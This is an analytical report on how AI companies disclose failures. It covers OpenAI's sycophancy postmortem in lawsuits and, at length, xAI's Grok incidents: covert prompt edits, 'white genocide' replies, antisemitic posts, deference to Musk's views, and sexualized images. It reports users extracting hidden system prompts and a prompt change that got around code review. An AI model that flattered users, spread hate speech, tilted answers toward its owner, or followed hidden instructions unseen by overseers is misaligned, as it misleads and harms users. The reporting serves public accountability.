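Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. An exception covers a party's own statements when the other side uses them. Lawyers call these party admissions, whether or not they confess to anything. An official post on OpenAI's website easily qualifies under the federal rules and California's Evidence Code. OpenAI could respond by using a related rule that lets a party show the jury the rest of a quoted document. In *Carrier*, that would restore the omitted words about the update OpenAI had rolled back.

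Courts can also admit the Model Spec as evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a police driver, the California Supreme Court held that an employer's own safety rules can be used this way. The rules do not settle the matter, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, and treating its rules as conclusive would discourage it from writing any.

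A separate doctrine limits the use of later repairs as evidence. If a landlord fixes a broken stair after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent. The repair may only show hindsight, and allowing it as proof could discourage people from fixing things. California's version, section 1151 of the Evidence Code, excludes later precautions as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". Federal Rule of Evidence 407 also excludes them as proof of a defective design or a need for a warning, but it admits them for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

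The difference comes from *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The plaintiff was hurt when an off-road vehicle crashed, and blamed its aluminum gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the switch because the claim was for strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective, not whether the maker was careless. The court also doubted that the old policy reason for excluding such evidence applied to mass producers, because a company that left a dangerous part in thousands of vehicles to keep a repair out of evidence would invite many more lawsuits.

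*Raine* and *Carrier* both combine strict liability with negligence. If OpenAI improved ChatGPT after a death, a California jury could hear about the change on the strict liability claim, but the judge would have to tell jurors to ignore it on the negligence claim. The rule could matter a good deal in two related cases. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, even though his mother's estate was suing in state court (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). On a design-defect claim, one jury might hear about a later safety fix while the other does not.

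For the April post, most depends on when the harm occurred:

| Case | Harm | When OpenAI published the post | What the post could help show |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lines* | March 28, 2025 | A month later | Little, since it concerns a later version |
| *Raine* | April 11, 2025 | 18 days later | Little, for the same reason |
| *Carrier* | July 2, 2025 | Nine weeks earlier | That OpenAI knew of the danger |

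The protection for repairs covers only measures taken after the injury, so it does not apply to the April rollback in *Carrier*. OpenAI's words are most damaging here because a claim for failure to warn requires a danger that the maker knew of or could have known of. On May 2, two months before Alice died, OpenAI wrote that flattering behavior could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. That sentence would help her mother's case more than the one in paragraph 92.

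Where the harm did come first, the rollback and new tests described in a postmortem are repairs. The analysis of what went wrong, which is the part outsiders learn most from, is arguably not a repair and so has less protection. Some federal courts have refused to protect this kind of analysis. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), for instance, an appeals court declined to extend Rule 407 to tests and reports made after a crash.

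### Whether liability discourages candor

OpenAI gave a fuller explanation than Google had after the Gemini images, and 42 attorneys general drew a definition and an industry-wide "admission" from it. Families and at least one state quoted OpenAI's apology in court, sometimes in claims about people who never used the update it described. A company that expects the same treatment might, on a cautious lawyer's advice, roll back a bad model and say as little as possible. *Ault* is only a partial answer to this problem, because its argument is about repairs. A manufacturer has to fix a dangerous product to avoid more injuries, but it can often do so without explaining the cause in public.

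The lawsuits give some reason to doubt that vagueness helps a company. The sentence that recurs in *Raine*, *Lines*, *Carrier* and the Florida complaint comes from OpenAI's short, general post of April 29, not the detailed postmortem three days later. A general apology may even be easier to use against a company, because it lacks the dates and technical limits that would tie it to one version of a model.

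A company also takes a legal risk by staying silent. The Raine family's lawyers criticize OpenAI at least as strongly for what it did not say as for what it said, accusing it of "hiding a dangerous safety flaw" until the day they sued. A company with a duty to warn can be held liable for not disclosing a danger it knows about, and subpoenas and pretrial discovery can bring out its internal records whether or not it published a blog post. Juries are also likely to be harsher on a company that concealed a problem than on one that disclosed it early.

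OpenAI's later behavior is mixed evidence on whether the lawsuits discouraged disclosure. In August 2026, with dozens of suits pending, it published the test result showing that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, so fear of litigation had clearly not stopped it from releasing bad news. But it had also dropped sycophancy scores from the system cards of its default models, and sycophancy is the fault that plaintiffs and attorneys general cite most. OpenAI has not said why, and there are possible innocent explanations, such as a change in testing priorities.

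Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by protecting some explanations. California already does this on a small scale by making expressions of sympathy after an accident inadmissible, though statements of fault can still be admitted. Federal law goes further in aviation, keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages while letting lawyers use the underlying facts. But the Board is independent and can demand evidence, and those safeguards would be missing if AI companies got the same protection for their postmortems. OpenAI investigated itself and left out facts that its employees later gave The New York Times.

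## xAI publishes Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" replies, May 2025

In May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave a very short account of what had gone wrong with Grok, then published the chatbot's system prompts on GitHub. OpenAI's postmortem, by contrast, explained a failure in training but included no prompts. For the second time in three months, someone had quietly changed Grok's instructions on a subject of personal concern to Musk.

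### An instruction to ignore critics, February 2025

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025. Within a week, users of X, the social network Musk also owns, were asking it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation there and to show the instructions behind its answer. One of the instructions it listed was "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." A reply reproduced by the Swedish site etn.se also contained a date line for the early hours of Sunday, February 23.

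Such recitations are unreliable, but this time xAI confirmed the line. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder and head of engineering, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help (Fortune, 2025). In another post, he blamed a recruit from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line after users complained.

Babuschkin also presented the episode as a point in xAI's favor. In his since-deleted post from that weekend about letting users see xAI's instructions, he said the company left its prompts unprotected on purpose, according to Windows Central. But the prompt told Grok never to display it, according to The Decoder (2025). Babuschkin said this was only meant to keep the text from appearing in replies by accident. In February, then, xAI tolerated people extracting its prompts but did not publish them.

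Outsiders could still test the instruction's effect on a small scale by comparing Grok's answers before and after the change, as Euronews (2025) did. With the instruction in place, Grok said it lacked the data to name the biggest spreader for certain, though it called Musk "a notable contender". After xAI removed the instruction, Grok answered "Elon Musk". The difference supports Babuschkin's account, but only weakly, because it comes from a single question.

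By April, Grok's answer had changed again. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The prompt alone could not explain the difference. The Decoder suspected retraining or some adjustment of the model's outputs. Grok also draws on fresh search results, which could have changed its answer without any action by xAI. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about its other controls too.

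### Baseball, HBO and South Africa

X users can tag Grok's account in a post and get a public reply. For several hours on Wednesday, May 14, many of those replies brought up "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans, particularly farmers, are victims of an extermination campaign. South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution (The Star, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*, 2025).

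Grok brought up South Africa in reply to questions that had nothing to do with it. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for the statistics of the Baltimore Orioles' Gunnar Henderson. Grok gave them, then began discussing attacks on white farmers. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions a question about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Another user asked for a speech by Pope Leo XIV in the language of the video game Fortnite. According to PC Gamer, Grok started well, then switched to the South African protest song "Kill the Boer". When people told Grok it was off topic, it sometimes apologized and then said more about South Africa.

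Aric Toler, a reporter at The New York Times, was the first to document the pattern. CNBC then got the same kind of reply from Grok, which made it unlikely that the screenshots were fake. CNBC's test was useful because X seems to have deleted many of the original replies.

People immediately suspected Musk. He grew up in South Africa and has promoted the genocide claim for years, and the first Afrikaners granted refugee status by President Trump were arriving in the United States that week. On May 13, Musk had written "So many crosses" when sharing a video of white crosses along a South African road, which the original poster said stood for murdered white farmers. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* speculates that Musk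 then changed the prompt, but acknowledges that it has no proof and that workers who saw Grok contradict Musk might have changed it on their own.

### A time of day but no text

xAI did not answer 404 Media's first request for an explanation, according to the copy of the story in the AI Incident Database. Late on Thursday, May 15, it posted a statement on X. The central sentence was that at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, "an unauthorized modification was made to the Grok response bot's prompt". The rest was nearly as brief.

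| What xAI disclosed | What xAI left out |
|---|---|
| When the change began | When it ended |
| That it was in the system prompt of the reply bot on X | The text |
| That it directed "a specific response on a political topic" | Which topic, and which response |
| That it violated "internal policies and core values" | Which policies, and any consequences for the person |
| That someone had circumvented the existing code review | Who, and how |

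In the central sentence of its statement, xAI did not say who acted. Gizmodo noticed that xAI had not called the person an employee, but some news outlets assumed the person was one. The Seattle Medium, for example, wrote that the company "did not identify the employee". xAI did promise to keep employees from bypassing review in future, which suggests that an employee was responsible but doesn't confirm it.

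With little else to go on, people examined the time xAI gave for the change. Gizmodo worked out that it was early afternoon in Qatar, where Musk was about to land while traveling with Trump. The time may be off by an hour, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time and California is on daylight time in May. A time of day also cannot identify who made the change, especially since Musk, who owns the company, is known for posting at all hours.

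The missing text matters more than the missing name because xAI's description fits two different events. Someone may have told Grok to raise white genocide in every conversation, which would be a crude propaganda campaign. Or someone may have written an instruction about how to answer questions on South Africa, which the model also applied to questions about baseball. That would be a botched attempt to fix one answer, much like February's. xAI could have shown which one happened by publishing a sentence or two of the instruction.

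The closest available version of the text came from Grok itself. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci posted what Grok gave as its temporary prompt, and one of Grok's accounts of its instructions included a requirement to treat the genocide as real and reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". That would support the propaganda reading, but when CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, its reply was no. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* rightly warned against trusting the recited prompt, because a model that has to explain why it keeps bringing up South Africa can easily generate an instruction that would account for it. In February, Babuschkin had confirmed the line users found, but xAI did not confirm any version of the May prompt.

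The missing end time for the altered prompt also makes it hard to tell whether that prompt caused a second incident. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust and suggested that someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the altered prompt, which reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives. xAI had restored the earlier prompt by the time it posted its statement. If it restored that prompt before Grok gave the Holocaust answer, the altered text did not cause the answer, and Grok's ordinary prompt would be the next thing to examine. As of May 19, xAI had not said whether the two incidents were connected. Two days later, Grok was answering questions on both subjects from mainstream academic sources.

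### Three promises

xAI's statement, most of which IT-Online reprinted, ended with three promises:

1. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok".
2. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
3. It would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

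Outsiders could check only the first promise, and only in part. There was some reason to doubt the second, which was to add checks on employees' changes to the prompt. The employee who changed it in February had not asked anyone, so xAI apparently had no review then that could stop a change. By May it had one, and someone got around it. Whether additional checks would work depended on how that review had failed, which xAI did not explain. The promise also covered employees, and if Gizmodo's guess about Musk was right, it is hard to see which employee would have blocked the change.

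### The first published prompts

The repository is named grok-prompts. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025) reproduces the files as they stood on May 16. They cover the Grok 3 chat assistant, the DeepSearch research feature, the Grok Explain feature on X, and the reply bot that had posted the "white genocide" replies. Anthropic had already been publishing Claude's prompts for nine months, though Neowin (2025) called this the first time a leading AI company had made such prompts public. xAI also included instructions for a search feature, which Anthropic withholds.

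The files are templates that xAI's software fills in before each conversation. The software includes the instructions about searching the web and X, and about remembering earlier conversations, only if those features are switched on. Readers can therefore see the instructions Grok might receive, but not which combination it received for a particular reply.

Journalists picked out the passage on skepticism, which TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* put in its subheading. xAI told the reply bot that it was "extremely skeptical", that it did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and that it held only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". xAI also told it to treat the search results it received as a first pass, not as its own beliefs, and to express uncertainty when unsure of an answer.

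These lines direct Grok's skepticism at mainstream authority and the media but not at anonymous accounts on X, which it also reads. Each line is easy to accept by itself, since few people would defend blind deference. If Grok discounts the media and its own search results, it has only truth-seeking and neutrality left, neither of which provides facts about South Africa or the Holocaust.

The passage is therefore a plausible alternative explanation for the Holocaust answer, and its publication let outsiders test that explanation. xAI had been selling access to Grok 3 through an API since April. Anyone could have asked the model about the death toll many times, with and without the skeptical lines in the prompt, and compared how often it expressed doubt. The model behind the API may differ from the one on X, so finding no difference would prove little. But a large difference would have given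 critics an argument about an instruction that xAI acknowledged as its own.

It isn't clear how old the passage was. xAI said it had restored the earlier prompt, which suggests that the lines were there before May 14. But Fortune (2025), writing in July about a further change, traced the warning about mainstream authority to an update two months earlier. If that is right, xAI may have rewritten the bot's prompt around the time of the incident without announcing it. The commit history can't resolve this because it begins after the incident. The digits 0330 in the file name of the chat assistant's prompt may stand for March 30, but the chat assistant is a separate product from the bot.

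### Objections and feedback

Programmers on the forum Hacker News were mostly unimpressed. In a discussion copied on the site frontpage, one called the release "faux transparency", and another objected that nothing proved these were the only prompts in use. Several recalled that X had similarly published its recommendation algorithm and then did not update the code for about two years. A few approved, including one who thought the release would put pressure on OpenAI.

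The most useful objection came from a commenter in another thread, also copied on frontpage, who wrote that publishing on GitHub means little unless the repository is the "source of truth" for changes. If Grok's software loads its prompt directly from the repository, every change to the prompt leaves a dated public record. But if someone at xAI copies the text to GitHub afterwards, that person can omit changes or post them late. xAI had promised to publish the prompts but had not said which method it would use.

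Some readers complained that the new files hardly mentioned South Africa. As an accusation of tampering, this was unfair, because xAI had already removed the offending text. But GitHub keeps old versions of files, so xAI could have committed the altered prompt and then the corrected one, which would have let anyone compare the two. It could have done this without naming the person responsible.

GitHub lets outsiders propose edits through pull requests, which the repository's owner can merge or close. There is only weak evidence for a story that xAI merged an outsider's edit soon after opening the repository and then hastily reversed it. Commenters in both Hacker News threads linked to the third pull request, one with the sarcastic remark that things were "going swimmingly well", but none described the edit or wrote that xAI had accepted it. The remark would fit a joke proposal that xAI never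 accepted as well as it would fit an embarrassing merge.

If the story is true, the person looking after the public files was careless a day or so after xAI had promised stricter review. Even then, the edit would have reached Grok only if the software loaded its prompt from the repository.

By October 2025, about 3,600 GitHub users had bookmarked xAI's prompt repository and 358 had copied it, according to its GitHub page. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* counted 4,135 bookmarks by May 2026. But xAI had promised only that the public could comment. It had not promised to reply, to explain why it rejected a suggestion, or to wait for comments before putting a change into use. For most rules, American agencies must publish a proposal, take comments, and respond to the significant ones. No one in either Hacker News thread mentions a line that xAI changed permanently because an outsider asked.

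### Whether a current prompt answers a complaint about an old one

Someone who asked Grok about baseball on May 14 and got a lecture on white genocide had a complaint about the prompt in use at the time. It was welcome that xAI published the prompt that replaced it, but the user still could not learn what Grok had been told, who had decided it, or whether the lecture was the intended result.

Publishing the prompts could only help with future incidents, and it would help less than it first appears. Publication exposes changes that a company makes through its normal process, but by xAI's own account, the May change bypassed that process. Unless the repository controlled what Grok received, a second unauthorized change would have altered the bot's behavior without changing the public files. The other two promises, the review and the monitoring team, addressed the May incident more directly,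 but outsiders could not inspect either.

Before May, critics who suspected a hidden instruction had to get Grok to reveal it and hope that it was genuine. Once xAI published the prompts, critics had an official text, and if it didn't explain Grok's behavior, they could ask xAI what else was shaping its answers. They had reason to ask within two months, when xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on an instruction that Willison found was missing from the published history.

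## Grok's antisemitic posts and the public record of its prompts, July 2025

On July 4, 2025, seven weeks after xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, Elon Musk wrote on X that the company had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference. He had been complaining about the chatbot since June, when it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. That was accurate, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

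On Sunday evening, xAI added several lines to the published prompt, including instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were "well substantiated". The Verge reported the change on Monday in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, so critics had the text a day before Grok's antisemitic posts.

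On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Many of the posts concerned a troll account named Cindy Steinberg, which had written cruelly about children killed in floods in Texas. Grok treated the surname as evidence that such cruelty was a pattern among Jews, and when a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, it named Hitler. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real X user and gave advice on breaking into his house. xAI switched off Grok's replies that afternoon and deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt that evening. It apologized on the night of July 11–12.

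The evidence for these dates varies in quality:

| Pacific time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 6, 4:01 PM | xAI publishes the "politically incorrect" line | Commit history |
| July 7, about 11 PM | A code change brings back old instructions | xAI's apology |
| July 8, 3:13 PM | xAI disables Grok's replies on X | xAI's apology; users saw the text replies stop |
| July 8, evening | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | Commit history |
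| July 15 | xAI tells Grok 4 to reason independently of Musk | Commit history |

The commit times may not match the times when Grok's own instructions changed. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, dated the July 6 change to Monday, July 7, in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). He may have meant the day it took effect, or he may have been a day off.

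### The published line as the cause

Most journalists blamed the line they could see in the published prompt. NPR wrote that Grok's behavior "appeared to stem" from the weekend's update. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek that pushing Grok toward political incorrectness would bring "a flood of politically incorrect posts".

The night xAI deleted the line from Grok's prompt, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick pointed out the deletion on Bluesky, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. The deletion is weak evidence that the line caused the posts, because a company in a scandal would probably delete any line that looked bad, whether or not it had found the cause. The deletion also seems to have come after xAI disabled the replies, in which case it can't be what stopped the posts.

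The New York Times later tested the published prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. The new lines had therefore made Grok less accurate on the question that annoyed Musk, even though they required claims to be well substantiated.

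By July 11, after a further update, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, according to the Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, so Mahadevan's image of a dial is too simple. A business version of Grok, which runs without these editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers.

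The test shows that the published prompts changed Grok's politics, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the July 8 posts. xAI added the lines on media bias and political incorrectness at the same time, so the results cannot separate their effects. Answering a survey question is also very different from replying in a thread full of neo-Nazis, so a prompt that makes a chatbot more conservative on taxes does not necessarily make it recommend Hitler.

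### Old instructions and an echo

In its apology, xAI blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares the text before it reaches the model. By xAI's account, the update added 11 instructions that the company had stopped using. They were active for 16 hours, until the shutdown. A Dutch website copied the apology in full under the title *Groks instructies*.

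xAI said it had run ablations, which are experiments that take out one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and had found three lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging. Together, xAI concluded, they led Grok to match whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. Musk had given a rougher version of this on July 9, when he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

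This account was much fuller than the one xAI gave in May, and some outside evidence supports it. CBS News reported that Grok seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified the woman it called Steinberg, then went back to attacking her, sometimes in the same conversation. Neo-Nazi accounts were also goading it. A bot instructed to match the tone of a thread might well behave like this.

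The timing also supports xAI's account. The "politically incorrect" line had been public for about 31 hours before the code change, and the flood of Hitler posts came only after the change. xAI restored the line within days, as The Verge noted in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. No second flood on that scale followed. The wording also supports xAI's account, because the published line at least required substantiation and the old line about giving offense did not.

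The 11 PM start time comes only from xAI, which did not publish the results of its ablations. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references, which are hard to explain as echoes of users' posts. Before xAI published the new prompt lines on Sunday, Grok had already told a user that Jewish executives dominate the major film studios and influence their content with progressive ideologies. The code change came too late to have caused that reply, and so did the new lines, unless Grok was receiving them before they appeared on GitHub.

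The old instructions probably turned a slanted bot into one that praised Hitler. The published line may still have contributed, since Grok presumably received both texts at once and they push in the same direction. xAI could have settled this by replaying the July 8 threads with neither text in the prompt, with each alone, and with both. It said it had simulated those threads to check its repair, so it already had most of what it needed. In its apology, xAI did not mention the published line or explain why it had deleted that line.

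### The sentence missing from the repository

Simon Willison checked xAI's apology against the repository of published prompts and reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending politically correct people appears nowhere in the repository's history. That absence matters more than which line was to blame, because xAI had itself confirmed that Grok ran for 16 hours on instructions missing from the public files.

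One possible innocent explanation for the gap is that xAI retired the instructions before it opened the repository in May. It called them "deprecated", a programmer's word for something old that people should no longer use. The "extremely skeptical" line, which Newsday quoted from GitHub in May, is also in the July block, so the block may be closely related to the spring prompt. If xAI was still using the whole block after mid-May, it had broken its promise to publish Grok's prompts. It did not say who wrote the instructions, when it retired them, or why. The reason could matter because, if xAI dropped them for causing trouble, it had been warned about the problem.

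In either case, a line in the repository is good evidence that xAI acknowledged the instruction, but a missing line is very weak evidence that Grok never received it. A researcher who reconstructed Grok as it ran on July 8 from the commit history alone would miss all three lines that xAI eventually blamed.

An incomplete record can also mislead careful readers. On July 8, journalists had an official text that seemed to explain the posts, so they had little reason to look for another. The published line and the one in the outdated prompt are so alike that people still confuse them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, for instance, describes the outdated prompt as including an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, but that wording comes from the published line.

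Willison proposed that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. He called the manual process "clearly not adequate for the job". xAI had more or less confirmed that the process was manual when it promised in its apology that the bot's new prompt "will be published".

Automatic updates would still have missed the July instructions if they copied only the main prompt file, because other software added those instructions. xAI would need to publish the complete instructions sent to the model, with users' posts removed. Outsiders would still have to trust that this was the real text, or test statistically whether Grok's answers fit it.

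xAI has since let the record lapse. As of September 2026, xAI had not updated the prompt repository since November 18, 2025, although it was still updating several of its other repositories. It is very unlikely that Grok's prompts went unchanged for ten months. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.

### Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions

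xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the Hitler posts. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

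In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying $22.50 for a month's access and getting Grok 4 to search for Musk's views on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok's displayed reasoning log showed a search for Musk's posts on the conflict and included the comment that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that TechCrunch got similar results on immigration and abortion, but that a question about the best type of mango led to no such search. The behavior was not consistent. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

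Willison doubted the obvious suspicion that xAI had told Grok to follow its owner, Elon Musk. Grok readily recited its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The recited prompt told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. This is only modest evidence against the suspicion, since xAI soon admitted that its bot on X had been running on unpublished instructions.

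Grok answered differently when Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported. It ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. A secret instruction to follow Musk on controversial subjects should have affected both answers. Willison guessed that when Grok was asked for its own opinion, it reasoned that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI, so it searched for Musk's views.

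xAI soon said much the same. By July 13 it had added a comment to the published prompt, which said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model was coming. On July 15 it explained on X that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". It added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

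xAI fixed a related fault in a separate commit. Grok 4 Heavy, the version for subscribers paying $300 a month, had given its surname as Hitler. According to xAI, the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found coverage of the "MechaHitler" posts. xAI instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. Willison (2025), in *xAI*, recorded that the company soon added the words "even when asked". Outsiders could see this small change only through the commit history.

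Of xAI's incidents, this one came closest to what the company had promised in May. Outsiders demonstrated a fault with a question that anyone could repeat, and within days xAI acknowledged it and published the text of its remedy. But xAI had said that the lasting fix would be in the model, and prompt files would not show whether that happened. Fast Company Middle East pointed out that xAI had not issued a system card for Grok 4 either. xAI's July 15 statement gave no figures on how often Grok consulted Musk's views before and after the change.

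Willison's suspicions about Grok 4 Heavy turned out to be less well supported. Howard had passed on a report from an anonymous subscriber that the model refused to show its system prompt and, when asked, agreed that its instructions forbade it. Willison thought this broke with xAI's earlier openness about its prompts. He then added two corrections to his post. The refusal might be a display bug, because the prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the website failed to show. And a prompt that one user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching. He concluded that outsiders could not tell whether these explanations were right.

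### What officials asked

Twenty House members, all but one of them Democrats, wrote to Musk before the apology. The Office of Congressman Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025) reprints their letter. The members asked what xAI had changed when Musk announced the improved Grok, and listed the model's parameters, training data, fine-tuning and moderation systems as possibilities. They did not ask about the system prompt, the one part of Grok that xAI had published. Their main evidence of a change came from a poor source, Grok's own claim that "Elon's recent tweaks" had loosened its filters.

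xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, replied in August in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said it had not involved any change to parameters, training data or fine-tuning. This answered much of the House members' list without settling what Musk's improvement had been. It also left out that someone at xAI had once written the faulty instructions on purpose; the bug was that they came back. Tom Suozzi, one of the three members who led the letter, said he was encouraged by such a thorough response.

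Fourteen senators and two House members, from both parties, made better use of xAI's disclosures in a July 21 letter, which the Office of Senator Hickenlooper posted. They held the company to its May promise of stricter prompt review and asked what checks it had put in place. This was a good question because an update to other software had now changed the bot's instructions, and a review that covered only edits to the prompt itself might have missed it. The signers also wrote, mistakenly, that xAI had blamed Grok's doubts about the Holocaust on an "unauthorized modification", but xAI's May statement did not mention the Holocaust. They did not ask why the repository lacked the sentence that xAI blamed for the July posts.

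Other Democrats worried about Grok's use in government. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI days after the posts, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). Ten House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Musk could change the government's version on his own, and what safeguards would prevent unauthorized changes. The Pentagon could not answer either question from a public repository; it would need its own access to the deployed prompt and control over who could edit it.

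Governments abroad responded to the posts without waiting for an explanation. NPR, citing Reuters, reported that Turkey blocked some access to Grok. Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission on July 9 to investigate a possible breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission confirmed the next day that it had received his letter and was in touch with X, according to Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments* (2025).

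The Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26, 2026, into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). PAP reported that Gawkowski said the Commission had acted at Poland's request, but by then he was complaining about sexualized images.

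## Grok's published safety rules and the sexualized images of January 2026

The sexualized images that Gawkowski complained about came from an image-editing feature that xAI opened to everyone on X in December 2025. The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk announced the feature on Christmas Eve. Anyone could tag Grok under another person's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some made the same requests with pictures of children.

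In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) put the number of sexualized images of women at 1.8 million or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 pictures. The figure for children therefore implies only about 100 such pictures in the sample. Chance alone could move that figure by a fifth in either direction, though even the low end would be more than 18,000 images. Ages are also hard to judge.

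xAI said nothing for days. On January 3, X's safety account blamed the users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same penalties as someone who uploaded it. It announced no change to Grok, as Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted. On January 8 xAI limited the reply bot's image features to paying subscribers. On January 14 X said it had stopped the bot from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The Washington Post found a day later that the standalone Grok app still undressed women, according to a lawsuit from that March, the City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026).

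### Rules that assumed good intent

Reporters could read some of Grok's rules because xAI had been publishing them since the "white genocide" replies. Belanger's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, published in Ars Technica in early January, reports that xAI had last updated the safety rules two months before. That made the rules about seven weeks older than the editing feature. They may help explain why Grok did not refuse the requests, but not why the sexualized images began to spread when they did.

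xAI gave these rules priority over all of Grok's other instructions. They forbid helping anyone who clearly intends to create or distribute child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions". They also tell Grok to "assume good intent" and explain that the words "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. A GitHub user's copy of what appears to be the whole Grok 4 prompt, pre63's *Safety Instructions*, has the same passages and was last active in December 2025.

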